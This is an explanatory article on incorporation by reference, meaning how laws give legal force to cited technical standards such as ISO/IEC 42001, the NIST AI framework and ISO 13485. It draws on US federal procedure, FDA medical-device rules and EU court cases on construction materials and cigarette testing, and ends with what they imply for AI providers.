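# Incorporation by reference: when standards cited in law bind AI developers

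## What happens when a law cites a standard?

Incorporation by reference gives a document legal effect by citing it in a law instead of reprinting it. Building codes, toy safety rules and fuel regulations have long relied on it. Laws on artificial intelligence now do something similar. They set a broad duty, such as managing risk or avoiding discrimination, and cite a technical standard or risk framework for the detail. How far a developer must follow the cited text depends on how the law cites it. Some citations make the text law, while others only reward developers for following it, or require them to read it and explain what they did.

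### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a document, usually written by a committee, that sets out requirements or methods and has no legal force of its own. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as a document established by consensus and approved by "a recognised body", as quoted by HL7 UK. The European Union's Regulation 1025/2012 on standardisation defines it as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". The word "shall" in a standard therefore means that an organisation must do something before it can claim conformity, not that it has a legal duty to do it. For that reason, some lawyers count standards as soft law, a term for principles, codes and guidance that are not legally binding on their own.

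Most standards bodies, the organisations that publish standards, are private. ISO, based in Geneva, has more than 165 members, one per country, and more than 23,000 standards, according to law professor Cary Coglianese's *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*. It publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. ASTM International, one of the largest American bodies, publishes standards for products ranging from toys to crude oil. In a few countries, including South Korea, the standards body is part of the state.

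Committees of company representatives, academics, officials and other interested people draft the standards. At ASTM, a draft must win a vote in a task group, then a subcommittee, then a main committee, and anyone who votes against it must give technical reasons in writing. The US government defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". Coglianese points out that a forceful participant can sway a committee, and that a stalemate can weaken the text to whatever everyone will tolerate. These problems matter much more once a law cites the standard than while companies are free to ignore it.

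The usual reasons for citing a standard, as Gerhard Leibrock (2002) gave them in a note for the European Commission, are that the legislator borrows expertise it lacks, saves public money, and can expect companies to accept rules that their own engineers helped to write. Speed is another reason, since a private body can revise a text without going through a government's rulemaking procedure. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also directs member states to use international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, so that exporters do not face a different rule at each border. The practice is common, and the Standards Council of Canada's *Guidelines for Incorporating Standards by Reference in Regulations* (2018) put the number of references to standards in Canadian regulations at over 5,000.

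ISO/IEC 42001 is one of two texts that come up repeatedly in AI law. Its full title is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), and it sets requirements for the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. ISO/IEC wrote it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products and services. The British standards body BSI describes it as certifiable, meaning that an outside auditor can check an organisation against it and issue a certificate. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular model.

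The other text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST intends it to be voluntary and to suit organisations in every sector, so it is more a framework than a standard in the strict sense, but legislators cite it in much the same way.

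### Static and dynamic reference

In the full sense of the term, incorporation by reference brings a document into a regulation "as if it were reproduced word for word", in the words of the Standards Council of Canada. A regulation can cite a single clause of a standard, cite the standard but exclude some of its clauses, or let companies choose between standards. For example, one Canadian provision allows biodiesel to meet either a Canadian standard or an ASTM one.

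Standards bodies often revise their texts every five years or so, but a static reference fixes one dated edition. When a Canadian regulation requires underground fuel tanks to meet CAN/ULC-S603-14, the "-14" stands for 2014, and a later edition does not apply until the regulator amends the regulation. An Illinois rule for a rural development programme, *Section 640.5 Incorporation by Reference*, expressly states that a citation of an outside organisation's standards "includes no new amendments or editions after the date specified".

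A dynamic reference adopts whichever edition of a standard is current. Baltimore County, Maryland, requires generators to comply with "the latest editions" of two fire-safety standards, in a clause that Coglianese reproduces. When the National Fire Protection Association revises either standard, the county's law changes without a vote in the county.

The Standards Council of Canada recommends dynamic references for sectors where technology moves fast, because a fixed edition soon goes out of date. It recommends static references wherever a regulation cites a particular clause, because a new edition may renumber the clauses and leave the citation pointing to the wrong one. The two recommendations would conflict for a law that cited only the bias-testing clause of an AI standard.

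Leibrock's deeper objection to dynamic references was that a legislature that leaves out the standard's date is no longer "master of the procedure" and has shifted part of its authority to organisations with no mandate to make law, which may be unconstitutional. US federal law prohibits dynamic references in agency regulations, and Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, treats this restriction as one of the main obstacles to keeping regulations current. But Leibrock did not much like static references either, because the law has to be amended each time the standard is revised.

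European drafters have tried compromises, such as letting the Commission update the list of editions without reopening the whole act. In another, a 1994 directive on refrigerator energy labels accepted measurements under either the May 1990 edition of a named standard or other standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. Leibrock found this confusing because a manufacturer might not know which text to use once the 1990 edition was replaced. A dynamic reference can also fail. One EU decision cited the "EN 45000 series" without a date, and the standards bodies then began replacing the series with a standard under a different number.

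### One clause, four citations

Suppose an invented document, Standard X, contains the clause "the provider shall test the system for bias before release". (Under the EU AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) A company releases a tool that ranks job applicants, and skips the test. If no law cites Standard X, skipping the test breaks no law, though the company cannot truthfully claim to conform to the standard and ordinary discrimination law still applies to it.

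Suppose a legislature enacts this rule: "Providers of hiring systems shall comply with the bias-testing clause of Standard X, 2026 edition." This is a mandatory reference, a citation that makes following the cited text the only lawful way to comply. A company that releases a covered hiring tool without the required test breaks the law on the day of release. The regulator has to prove that the clause covered the tool and that no test took place. It does not have to prove bias, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that the tool is fair. The company can still dispute the regulator's facts, argue that some check it did run counts as a "test", or challenge the citation itself, for instance on the ground that the legislature had no power to adopt a private text in this way. It cannot argue that it had a better method unless the law lets the regulator accept equivalents.

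A legislature might instead write: "Hiring systems shall not disadvantage applicants because of race or sex. The regulator shall presume that a system which conforms to Standard X meets this requirement." Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity. Skipping the test does not in itself break this law, because Standard X is only one way to meet the requirement. But a company that skips it loses the presumption and must show that its tool complies using other evidence, such as an audit with a different method. If it cannot, or if the tool does disadvantage one group, the company is in breach. If the company had conformed to Standard X, the regulator would have had to prove that the tool did not meet the requirement.

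EU product law works on this model, and the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Adam Leon Smith stresses in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that providers may rely on any other standard, or even an internal company specification, but must then produce their own documentation of how it meets the law's requirements. Smith calls the officially cited standard "the safest path", though it may well seem like the only path to a small company that cannot afford the others.

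The third version makes compliance a defence: "In a claim of discrimination by a hiring system, it is a defence that the defendant complied with Standard X." Some US state laws on AI use the NIST framework in this way. The company that skipped the test has not broken the law by doing so, and nothing happens until somebody sues. The claimant must then prove discrimination as in any other lawsuit. The company can deny that the tool discriminated or rely on any other defence the law allows, but it cannot use this one. As drafted, the defence requires a company to prove that it complied with all of Standard X, not only the bias clause.

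Complying with a standard gives manufacturers a stronger defence in some US states than in others. Coglianese reports that under product liability statutes in Kentucky and Indiana, a manufacturer that conformed to the standards of the day gains a rebuttable presumption that its product was not defective, so an injured buyer can still win with good enough evidence. Washington State only lets the judge or jury consider whether the product conformed. The word "presumption" appears in more than one form of citation, since in Kentucky it helps a defendant in a lawsuit, while in EU product law it helps a company show a regulator that its product is fit to sell.

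Last, the legislature could enact: "Providers of hiring systems shall take Standard X into account when they plan their testing, and shall publish an explanation of how they did so." This creates a duty to consider the standard, so a company may lawfully skip a test the standard calls for if it considered the relevant clause, decided against it and published its reasons. It is in breach if it ignored Standard X or published nothing. The regulator has to prove the breach, which is easy if the company published no explanation but hard if it published one and did not actually consider the standard. Unless the law also requires good reasons, the regulator cannot overturn the company's decision.

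American federal agencies follow a similar but stricter rule. Emily Bremer explains in The Regulatory Review's *Introducing Incorporation by Reference* that a 1995 statute requires agencies to use available consensus standards instead of writing their own. An agency may decline if the standard would conflict with other law or be impractical, but it must report that decision to the White House budget office.

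If companies expect expensive lawsuits, a statutory defence could lead more of them to run the bias test than a duty to consider would, even though the defence is optional. The duty binds every company it covers, but a company may be able to meet it with a page of reasons.

### What decides whether the cited text binds

The consequences of citing a standard can differ "depending on where and how the standard is referenced", as Bremer said in an interview for ASTM's *Standards, Regulations and Incorporation by Reference*. To find out whether a cited standard binds a company, a reader can start with the verb in the citing law. "Shall comply with" makes the reference mandatory, but "shall presume", "it is a defence that" and "shall take into account" do not, no matter how often "shall" appears in the standard itself.

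When a law cites a standard, the edition it cites determines which text applies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the NIST framework, and NIST is now preparing a revised version. A law that cites version 1.0 will keep the 2023 text, while one that cites the latest version will incorporate the revision, whatever it contains.

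Even the name of a cited standard may change. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by the next day NIST's topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change existing legal definitions for now. If NIST renames the framework too, a court may have to decide whether a statute that cites the old title covers the new document.

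Publication comes next, because governments generally cannot enforce rules they have kept from the people who must obey them. A US agency cannot enforce an unpublished regulation against someone who had no actual notice of it. The agency can meet the publication requirement by citing a standard if the director of the Office of the Federal Register approves and the standard is "reasonably available" to those affected. In the EU, the corresponding step for a presumption of conformity is the notice in the Official Journal.

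It is easy to overlook whom a law addresses when it cites a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that provide AI and those that use it, but a law that cites it may bind only one group. The 1995 American statute binds agencies, not developers. Washington State's provision on product standards is addressed to the judge and jury.

Finally, the effect of a mandatory reference depends on who can enforce it. A regulator may be able to impose fines, only an injured applicant may be able to go to court, or nobody may have the power to enforce it. In the last case, the company that skipped the bias test has broken the law, but in practice it is in about the same position as before any law cited Standard X.

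## When does a cited standard become binding in US federal law?

A standard becomes binding in US federal law when an agency with power over the subject issues a regulation that requires people to follow it, and the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations, approves the citation. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules in force, contains thousands of these citations. The one that matters most to AI developers so far took effect in February 2026. It requires makers of medical devices, including AI-enabled ones, to follow a quality management standard that ISO published in 2016.

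### The approval procedure

The Freedom of Information Act, at 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register. A cited standard counts as published there only if it is reasonably available and the Director of the Federal Register has approved it.

The Director's rules in 1 CFR part 51 set out the steps. If an agency with authority over hiring software wanted to require the software's makers to follow the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, it would have to summarise the standard in the preamble to its proposed rule and explain how to get a copy. The Office added this requirement in a 2014 rule. After considering public comments, the agency would send the Director a written request at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule, and file a copy of the standard with the Office. The Director must reply within 20 working days of receiving everything.

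The final rule must also use the words "incorporated by reference", identify the standard by title, date, edition, publisher and number, and state that following the standard is required. Printing the rule in the Federal Register does not count as approval.

The Director checks whether a publication is complete and easy to handle, including whether it is bound and has numbered pages. The criteria do not cover the quality of the standard. The agency itself must defend its choice of standard, in its responses to public comments and in court if it is sued.

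Federal rules ban dynamic references, so approval covers only one edition of a standard. To adopt a later edition, the agency must publish a notice, amend the Code of Federal Regulations, file the new text and notify the Director of the Federal Register.

### When an agency misses a step

Some agencies have ignored the procedure. In 1979 the Office of the Federal Register reported numerous incorporations in the Code that its Director had never approved, and warned that they lacked the legal standing the statute offers.

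The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had shown the possible consequences two years earlier in *Appalachian Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1977). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued a rule on the structures that power plants use to draw cooling water. The rule required anyone choosing the best available technology to consider "the information contained in the Development Document", a separate EPA publication. The EPA had neither printed the document in the Federal Register nor obtained the Director's approval, and 58 electric utilities challenged the rule.

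The EPA relied on the exception for people with actual notice of an unpublished rule, arguing that the utilities knew about the document and could have read it. The court held that being able to obtain a document does not give someone notice of what it requires. The Development Document ran to 273 pages, including a 39-page bibliography and a list of 55 references, some of them unavailable, and nobody could tell which parts counted as "information". The court held that the rule could not impose obligations on the utilities and sent it back to the EPA, which could republish it properly.

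The EPA's rule only required utilities and the officials issuing permits to consider the document, which is about the weakest legal effect a citation can have. The court still applied the full publication requirement, because considering the document was mandatory. A federal rule telling AI developers to "consider" a risk framework would probably need the Director's approval as well.

The exception for actual notice might still apply to some developers. A company whose engineers helped write a standard could hardly deny knowing its contents, though the agency would also have to show that the company knew which clauses the rule required.

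### Why agencies cite private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which Congress passed in 1996 (American National Standards Institute, *Laws and Policies*), requires agencies to prefer consensus standards to their own. It turned Circular A-119, an existing policy of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, into law. In the current version of the circular, OMB (2016) encourages agencies to draw on private expertise, take part in standards bodies and "minimize reliance on government-unique standards" where an existing standard would work.

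Both texts bind agencies, not companies, and they matter only once an agency has decided to regulate or buy something. If a federal agency decided to write rules for AI developers, both would seem to favor ISO/IEC 42001, which came out of a consensus process, over the NIST framework, which a government agency wrote.

Congress specifically requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make its manufacturing rules for medical devices conform, as far as practicable, to internationally recognised standards for quality management.

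### ISO 13485 and AI medical devices

ISO 13485 sets requirements for the system of procedures and records a company uses to design, make and monitor medical devices. In *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), FDA incorporated the 2016 edition into a new Quality Management System Regulation, which replaced rules from 1996. Many manufacturers already followed ISO 13485 to sell abroad, and FDA estimated that ending the duplication would save at least $532 million a year, net of costs.

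Some commenters objected that ISO had not meant the standard to set regulatory requirements. FDA answered that agencies use incorporation by reference precisely to give privately written standards legal effect, and that the incorporated text has "the force and effect of law".

FDA incorporated all of ISO 13485, including the introduction, but said that the explanatory notes create no legal requirements. ISO 13485 refers to other standards, but FDA incorporated only the definitions from one of them, ISO 9000. It did not incorporate ISO 14971, the main standard on risk management for medical devices, although it said that manufacturers might find it helpful. Where a clause of ISO 13485 conflicts with the federal statute on medical devices, the statute prevails.

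A company that sells software for spotting possible strokes on brain scans must document a quality management system that meets ISO 13485 and follow clause 7.3, on design and development. Most makers of the lowest-risk devices are exempt from that clause, but FDA applies it to any device "automated with computer software", so an AI company cannot avoid it by arguing that its product is low-risk. Clause 7.1 requires the company to document how it manages risk and keep records of that work. Clause 7.3.9 requires procedures for controlling design changes and determining how significant each one is. Retraining the model on new scans would presumably count as a design change.

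If a hospital complains that the software missed a stroke, the company must review the complaint and keep records of any investigation. FDA has added requirements for what these records include, such as the complainant's contact details and the company's reply, and has also added rules on labelling. Because of these additions, a company that fully follows ISO 13485 can still break the regulation.

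None of this sets a minimum accuracy for the stroke detector or requires a test for bias. ISO wrote the standard for all kinds of medical devices, and the 2016 edition has no clause specific to machine learning. The regulation governs how the company works. FDA considers a device's performance mainly in a separate review before sale, which only some devices need.

The regulation also does not apply to makers of components, and FDA's definition of a component includes software. If the stroke detector runs on a model licensed from a large AI developer, that developer therefore has no duty under the regulation. FDA encourages component makers to follow the regulation voluntarily and maintains that it has the power to extend the rule to them. The device maker remains responsible, and clause 7.4 requires it to control what it buys. It may well pass some of those demands on to the developer by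 contract. If the AI developer sold the stroke detector itself, it would be the manufacturer and the whole regulation would apply.

### What an inspector can cite

FDA began enforcing the new regulation on 2 February 2026. Its inspectors use a revised manual, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), and FDA slides on the new inspections match areas such as management oversight to clauses of ISO 13485. According to FDA's FAQ, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), inspectors can now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they could not do under the old rules. They can also look at records created before February 2026.

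FDA does not require companies to hold private certificates of conformity to ISO 13485, and it does not accept them in place of an inspection, partly because it does not supervise most of the auditors who issue them. It does accept some audits from an international programme that it helps to run.

Risk management quickly became the most common problem inspectors found. *The QMSR is Here* (Mullen and Petrikovsky, 2026) reports that more than 20 percent of inspectors' written observations fell under clause 7.1. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* ranked outsourcing problems second, which is relevant to any device maker that relies on someone else's model.

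The first formal warning went to Linemaster Switch Corporation, which makes foot pedals for medical equipment, on 27 May 2026. In *Linemaster Switch Corporation* (2026), FDA accused the company of failing to document its risk management "as required by ISO 13485:2016, Clause 7.1". Its procedure did not define who carried out and approved the work, when to update the documents, or how to use complaints and recalls. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) notes that FDA alleged the pedals were "adulterated", the statutory term for a device whose maker has broken the manufacturing rules, even if the device itself has no defect. FDA can act against an adulterated device and the people responsible, and can refuse the device entry to the country.

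A second letter, to Koven Technologies on 21 July, went further by pointing to potential risks missing from the company's files, Mullen and Petrikovsky report. They expect FDA to keep challenging the substance of risk files as well as the procedures behind them. Neither letter concerned AI, but if FDA took the same approach to the stroke detector, an inspector could ask why its risk file did not mention that the model might perform worse on scans from a different machine.

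An FDA inspector could not cite a company for departing from ISO 14971, because FDA did not incorporate it. The inspector would have to cite a violation of ISO 13485 or of a requirement FDA wrote itself.

### New editions and "recognised" standards

If ISO revises ISO 13485, the legal requirements for American manufacturers do not change at first. FDA says it will evaluate the revision and, if appropriate, amend the regulation through rulemaking. FDA also sits on the ISO committee responsible for the standard, so it should know about a revision in advance.

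Rulemaking is slow, however. FDA proposed to incorporate the 2016 edition in February 2022, issued the final rule two years later and then gave companies another two years to prepare. The standard was almost ten years old when it became binding. If other countries moved to a new edition sooner, manufacturers would again face two sets of requirements, which is the problem FDA set out to solve.

FDA has a quicker but weaker way to use standards. Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can "recognise" a standard by publishing a notice, without writing a regulation. A company applying to sell a device may then meet the requirements that the standard covers either by declaring conformity to it or by submitting other evidence. Recognition is closer to the European presumption of conformity than to a mandatory reference.

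Clause 7.1 of ISO 13485 requires the maker of the stroke detector to manage risk. The maker can choose whether to use the method in ISO 14971, because ISO 14971 is only a recognised standard. But under section 501(e) of the same Act, a device is adulterated if its maker declares conformity to a recognised standard and the device does not conform.

Recognition may be more useful for AI because FDA can add a new standard or edition without spending four years on it. The drawback is that companies don't have to use the standard.

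### The NIST framework in federal law

As of late 2026, no federal regulation appears to incorporate ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework or any other standard written specifically for AI. This is hard to prove because the Code of Federal Regulations covers so many subjects. Anyone who needs certainty can check the government's official lists of approved incorporations, arranged by agency.

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI. The Act gave NIST no power to enforce the framework, and a developer does not break federal law by ignoring it.

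Federal agencies' use of the framework does not seem to have made it binding on companies, although people often say it has. The framework came closest to binding force under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for federal guidelines for critical infrastructure that drew on the framework, and then told agencies to take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and agencies seem never to have imposed the mandate. Even while it was in force, the order instructed agencies and did not itself require a power company or an AI developer to follow the framework.

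OMB's memoranda on how the government uses AI, such as M-25-21 of April 2025, also bind agencies. A company that sells AI to an agency may find some of the same requirements in its contract, but they bind the company only through that contract, so a competitor with no government customers has no such duty. The framework also doesn't become binding when an agency recommends it in guidance. FDA said that its own guidance documents set out the agency's current thinking and "do not set forth regulatory requirements".

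A text written by NIST can become binding. For example, the Defense Department's 2024 rule on contractors' cybersecurity incorporates NIST's Special Publication 800-171 by reference. Part 51 would not prevent another agency from incorporating NIST's AI framework in the same way. The Director presumes that an agency should not incorporate its own publications, but that would be an obstacle only for NIST, not for another agency such as a transport regulator.

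That regulator would first need authority from Congress over the developers it wanted to bind. The framework's wording might be a harder problem. NIST wrote it as a set of outcomes for organisations to choose from and adapt to their needs, so a rule that only required developers to comply with it would leave them unsure which outcomes were compulsory. The EPA lost in 1977 partly because the utilities could not tell what they were supposed to consider.

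## Do EU courts treat cited standards as law?

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, treats an officially cited European standard as part of EU law, but companies don't always have to follow it. Harmonised standards are European standards that CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. In 2016 the Court held that one of them was part of EU law even though companies could comply with the legislation in another way. In 2022 and 2026 it dealt with ISO test methods that an EU directive had made compulsory for cigarettes. Those methods bind the manufacturers, and they can also bind people who want the cigarettes tested differently.

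All three cases came from national judges. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can pause a case and put questions to the Court of Justice, which answers them and sends the case back. The Court of Justice can only answer questions about EU law, so in 2016 it had to decide whether a text from a private committee counted as EU law.

### The Dublin youth centre

James Elliott Construction bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to lay under the floors of a youth centre it was building in Ballymun, Dublin. After the work ended, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. James Elliott spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt in 2008. The Irish High Court found that the rock contained pyrite, a sulphur-bearing mineral, and that rock dug out of the building failed the Irish standard for such material, partly because of its sulphur content. Irish Asphalt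 had therefore broken its duty under Irish sales law to supply goods of merchantable quality that were fit for their purpose.

The Irish standard was a national version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242:2002. When Irish Asphalt appealed, the Irish Supreme Court had doubts about the "legal nature" of harmonised standards, as RENFORCE (2017), a law blog at Utrecht University, recounts. Nobody had asked the Court of Justice before whether it could interpret one, according to Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards?*

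There were good reasons to doubt that harmonised standards were law. Since 1985 the EU has followed what it calls the New Approach to product law. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* describes this as a system in which directives set only the essential requirements and private bodies set the technical detail. CEN, which adopted EN 13242, is one of those bodies. The directive on construction products even said that harmonised standards "must remain non-mandatory texts".

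In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the standard at issue "forms part of EU law" and that the Court could interpret it. It relied on earlier cases in which it had interpreted texts that no EU institution wrote, on the ground that those texts implemented an EU act. It had also held in 1993 that it could interpret a measure with no binding effect.

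Once the Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, rock that met the standard was presumed to conform to the directive. It could carry the CE mark and be sold anywhere in the EU, and member states could not add requirements of their own. People had to consult the standard to find out whether a particular load of rock qualified. The Court concluded, mainly for these reasons, that the standard was part of the law.

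The judges also pointed to the Commission's control over the drafting, although lawyers still argue about how much control it must exercise. The Commission had specified the products and properties that the standard should cover, and CEN had to submit a work programme, annual progress reports and its final drafts. In 2014 the Commission had also won a case against Germany, which had imposed requirements on construction products beyond those in the harmonised standards.

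The Court accepted that a manufacturer could still prove by other means that its product satisfied the directive, but said this option did not cancel the standard's legal effects. It never said that a manufacturer had to use the standard.

None of this helped Irish Asphalt. The Irish court had asked whether it was limited to the sulphur test named in the standard, carried out when the rock was supplied, and whether it must presume that rock made to the standard was of merchantable quality. The Court of Justice answered no to both. The directive's purpose was to remove obstacles to trade, and its presumption only allowed a product onto the market. National law governed whether the seller had fulfilled its contract with the buyer, so an Irish judge could use later tests and different methods.

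### A compulsory test for cigarettes

The Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 is worded quite differently and makes its reference to standards mandatory. It sets maximum levels of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide for cigarettes, and Article 4(1) says these emissions "shall be measured on the basis of" ISO standards that it lists by number.

The ISO method is flawed because cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke during a laboratory test, whereas smokers cover the holes with their fingers and lips. When the Dutch public health institute used a more realistic method, emissions were on average about three times as high, according to TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court* (2025). TabakNee is the website of the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, which brought the case.

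In 2018 the foundation and 14 other applicants asked the Dutch product safety authority to take cigarettes off the market if they exceeded the limits when smoked as intended. The authority refused, and the dispute reached the District Court in Rotterdam, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 4(1) was valid. The EU had never published the ISO standards in the Official Journal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld Article 4(1) of the directive in February 2022 (*Filter cigarettes*, 2022). The directive allows no measuring method other than the ISO methods it cites. EU legislation may refer to a private body's technical standards without reprinting them, provided that the reference is clear, precise and predictable in its effect. Article 4(1) met that test, although it gives no edition for any of the ISO standards. The tobacco industry's part in developing the methods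 at ISO did not make the article invalid either.

The judgment then held that a standard made mandatory by EU legislation binds the general public only if the Official Journal has published the standard itself. Companies are bound without publication if they can get the official text through their national standards body. This is harder on companies than the American ruling in *Appalachian Power*, which did not treat access to a document as notice.

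If the ISO method did not bind the foundation, a national court would need another way to check the cigarettes. The Court of Justice left the choice to the national judge, but said that the method must suit a cigarette "consumed as intended", reflect scientific developments or international standards, and start from a high level of health protection.

This was awkward to apply because the foundation did not sell cigarettes itself but wanted an authority to act against companies that did. If the judge used the ISO method, the foundation would in effect be bound by a text that did not legally bind it. If the judge used another method, a manufacturer could lose its market after passing the only test the directive allowed. In Maastricht University's *Transparency and legal certainty of the references to international standards*, Volpato called the judgment a milestone but found its reasoning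 "purposefully elusive" on the core issues.

### What the 2026 judgment changed

The Rotterdam court ruled that the ISO standards could not be enforced against the foundation, and that the ISO method was inconsistent with the directive because it took too little account of blocked filters. The Dutch authorities appealed, supported by Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other companies, and the appeal court sent new questions to the EU Court of Justice. The foundation had read the standards by then, and the appeal court asked whether that made a difference.

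Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advised the Court on the case, thought the 2022 judgment had confused companies with individuals in general. It could be read narrowly, to let a national court use another method only if the manufacturers had no access to the ISO standards, or broadly, to let it also do so if somebody like the foundation had no access. Emiliou preferred the narrow reading, by TabakNee's account, but also suggested that the failure to publish the standards might make Article 4(1) invalid, and that the Court should hear further argument on this.

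On 21 April 2026, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which hears the Court's most important cases, ruled against the foundation in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026). It held that "individuals who have had access" to the official ISO texts cannot demand a different measuring method on the ground that the Official Journal never published the standards. The foundation had read the standards and could rely on them in court, so it had to accept the ISO method when it claimed that cigarettes exceeded the limits.

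The foundation had some success on access. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the rule of law requires access to compulsory ISO standards to be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". Otherwise a group protected by EU legislation could not check whether companies comply with the legislation. If such a group asks an EU institution for the text under the rules on public access to documents, the public interest in disclosure outweighs the standards body's intellectual property rights.

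The EU, rather than the reader, must pay for that access. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the EU legislature had used these standards to impose obligations in order to protect interests such as human health. The judgment does not seem to require ISO to give up its income, so the Commission could presumably buy a licence.

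The Court asked whether this foundation had in fact seen the text, and held it to the ISO method without first requiring the EU to give everyone free access. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) says that anyone could view the standards in the library of NEN, the Dutch standards body. This helps a campaigner who can travel there, but it falls short of general access.

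TabakNee immediately noticed an odd consequence of the judgment. A group that has never read the standards might still be able to ask for a more realistic test because, under the 2022 ruling, unpublished standards do not bind the public. But its opponents could presumably give it a copy, and a national court might well find a way to avoid rewarding a claimant for refusing to read the standards.

### "Part of EU law" does not mean "compulsory"

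Both standards had legal effects, but the crushed rock and cigarette cases differ because of the directives that cited them. The construction directive gave advantages to products that met EN 13242 but left other ways to comply, so a rock supplier could ignore the standard and prove its case differently. The tobacco directive named only one way to measure, so a cigarette maker could not choose its own test.

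If a standard counts as part of EU law, the Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning, so each clause has the same meaning in every member state. Member states must also respect the advantages that come with the standard. This status does not make it illegal for a company to depart from the standard.

Germany's standards body, DIN, argues in *ECJ strengthens the proven division of labour*, written after a 2024 judgment on access to toy safety standards, that the phrase "part of EU law" must be "understood with restrictions", since private organisations write harmonised standards and companies use them voluntarily. The law firm Redeker Sellner Dahs had reached a similar view in a 2020 opinion for the German economics ministry. It treated *James Elliott* as a ruling about the Court's power to interpret standards. In the firm's view, the ruling did not turn standards into binding legislation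 or justify the tighter control that the Commission had since introduced.

Academics have generally seen a bigger change. Medzmariashvili predicted before the judgment that a ruling along these lines would create "a New Approach to the New Approach". Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, still calls the standards non-binding, but thinks the Court opened the way for judges to become much more involved in technical standardisation.

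A stronger objection is that the standards are not voluntary in practice. In *Is It Really All About the Money*, Kanevskaia argues that the Court has been undermining their voluntary status since the 2012 case *Fra.bo*, because the presumption of conformity is too strong for companies to rely on other evidence. *Fra.bo* only partly supports this, because it concerned a German private body's certification of pipe fittings and whether EU rules on free movement of goods applied to that body. Still, the Court considered what happened in the market, not just the voluntary label.

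An older EU directive, quoted in *James Elliott*, made a similar concession. It required member states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules, including those that were compulsory only "de facto", such as national laws that presumed conformity for anyone who followed a cited specification. At least for the purpose of spotting trade barriers, the legislature evidently understood that such a presumption can put real pressure on companies.

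DIN is right about a company's legal duty, and *James Elliott* supports it by allowing other proof of compliance. But the company's freedom in practice depends on what the other proof costs and whether regulators and customers will accept it. If hardly any companies use other proof, Kanevskaia's description is more useful to a company deciding what to do.

### What this would mean for an AI provider

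None of these cases concerned AI, so what follows is inference. Suppose an EU law said "the error rate of hiring systems shall be measured by ISO method Y". Suppose also that method Y tests systems on neat, complete CVs, and that a provider's tool makes three times as many mistakes on the CVs people really send.

The provider would have to use method Y even if the Official Journal had printed only its number, because the provider could get the text from its national standards body. It could not substitute a method it thought better. But if the tool passed, a regulator would have difficulty using a more realistic test to claim that the tool exceeded the legal error rate.

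A group representing job applicants would be entitled to read method Y free of charge, at the EU's expense. But like the foundation, it probably could not insist on realistic CVs. It could campaign to change the law or challenge the law's validity. In a challenge, the 2022 judgment would limit its evidence, because the Court refused to judge the tobacco directive by studies that appeared after the directive was adopted. That would be a serious limit in AI, where researchers may discover a test's flaws only after companies have used it for a year or two.

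The method might matter less in an ordinary lawsuit. An employer who sued the provider for selling a bad tool could cite *James Elliott* to argue that a test for market access does not control proof in a contract dispute. The argument is weaker here because *James Elliott* did not involve a compulsory method.

Now suppose the rule cites a voluntary harmonised standard, which is how Article 40 of the AI Act works. The provider could ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. If it followed the standard, and a German and a Spanish court disagreed about what "representative" data meant in a clause, either court could ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. That interpretation would apply across the EU, even if the committee that wrote the clause had intended something else.

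The applicants' group would also have more choice of evidence than under a mandatory reference. Nothing in the cigarette judgments suggests that it would have to use the standard's own test to prove a breach of the Act, because those judgments depended on a directive that allowed no other test. The group could offer results from real CVs, though a provider that had followed the standard would initially be presumed to comply.

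It is less clear whether a member state could demand extra tests from a provider that had followed the standard. In *James Elliott*, the ban on extra requirements came from the construction directive's free-movement rule, so for AI the answer would depend on the AI Act, not just on whether the standard is part of EU law.

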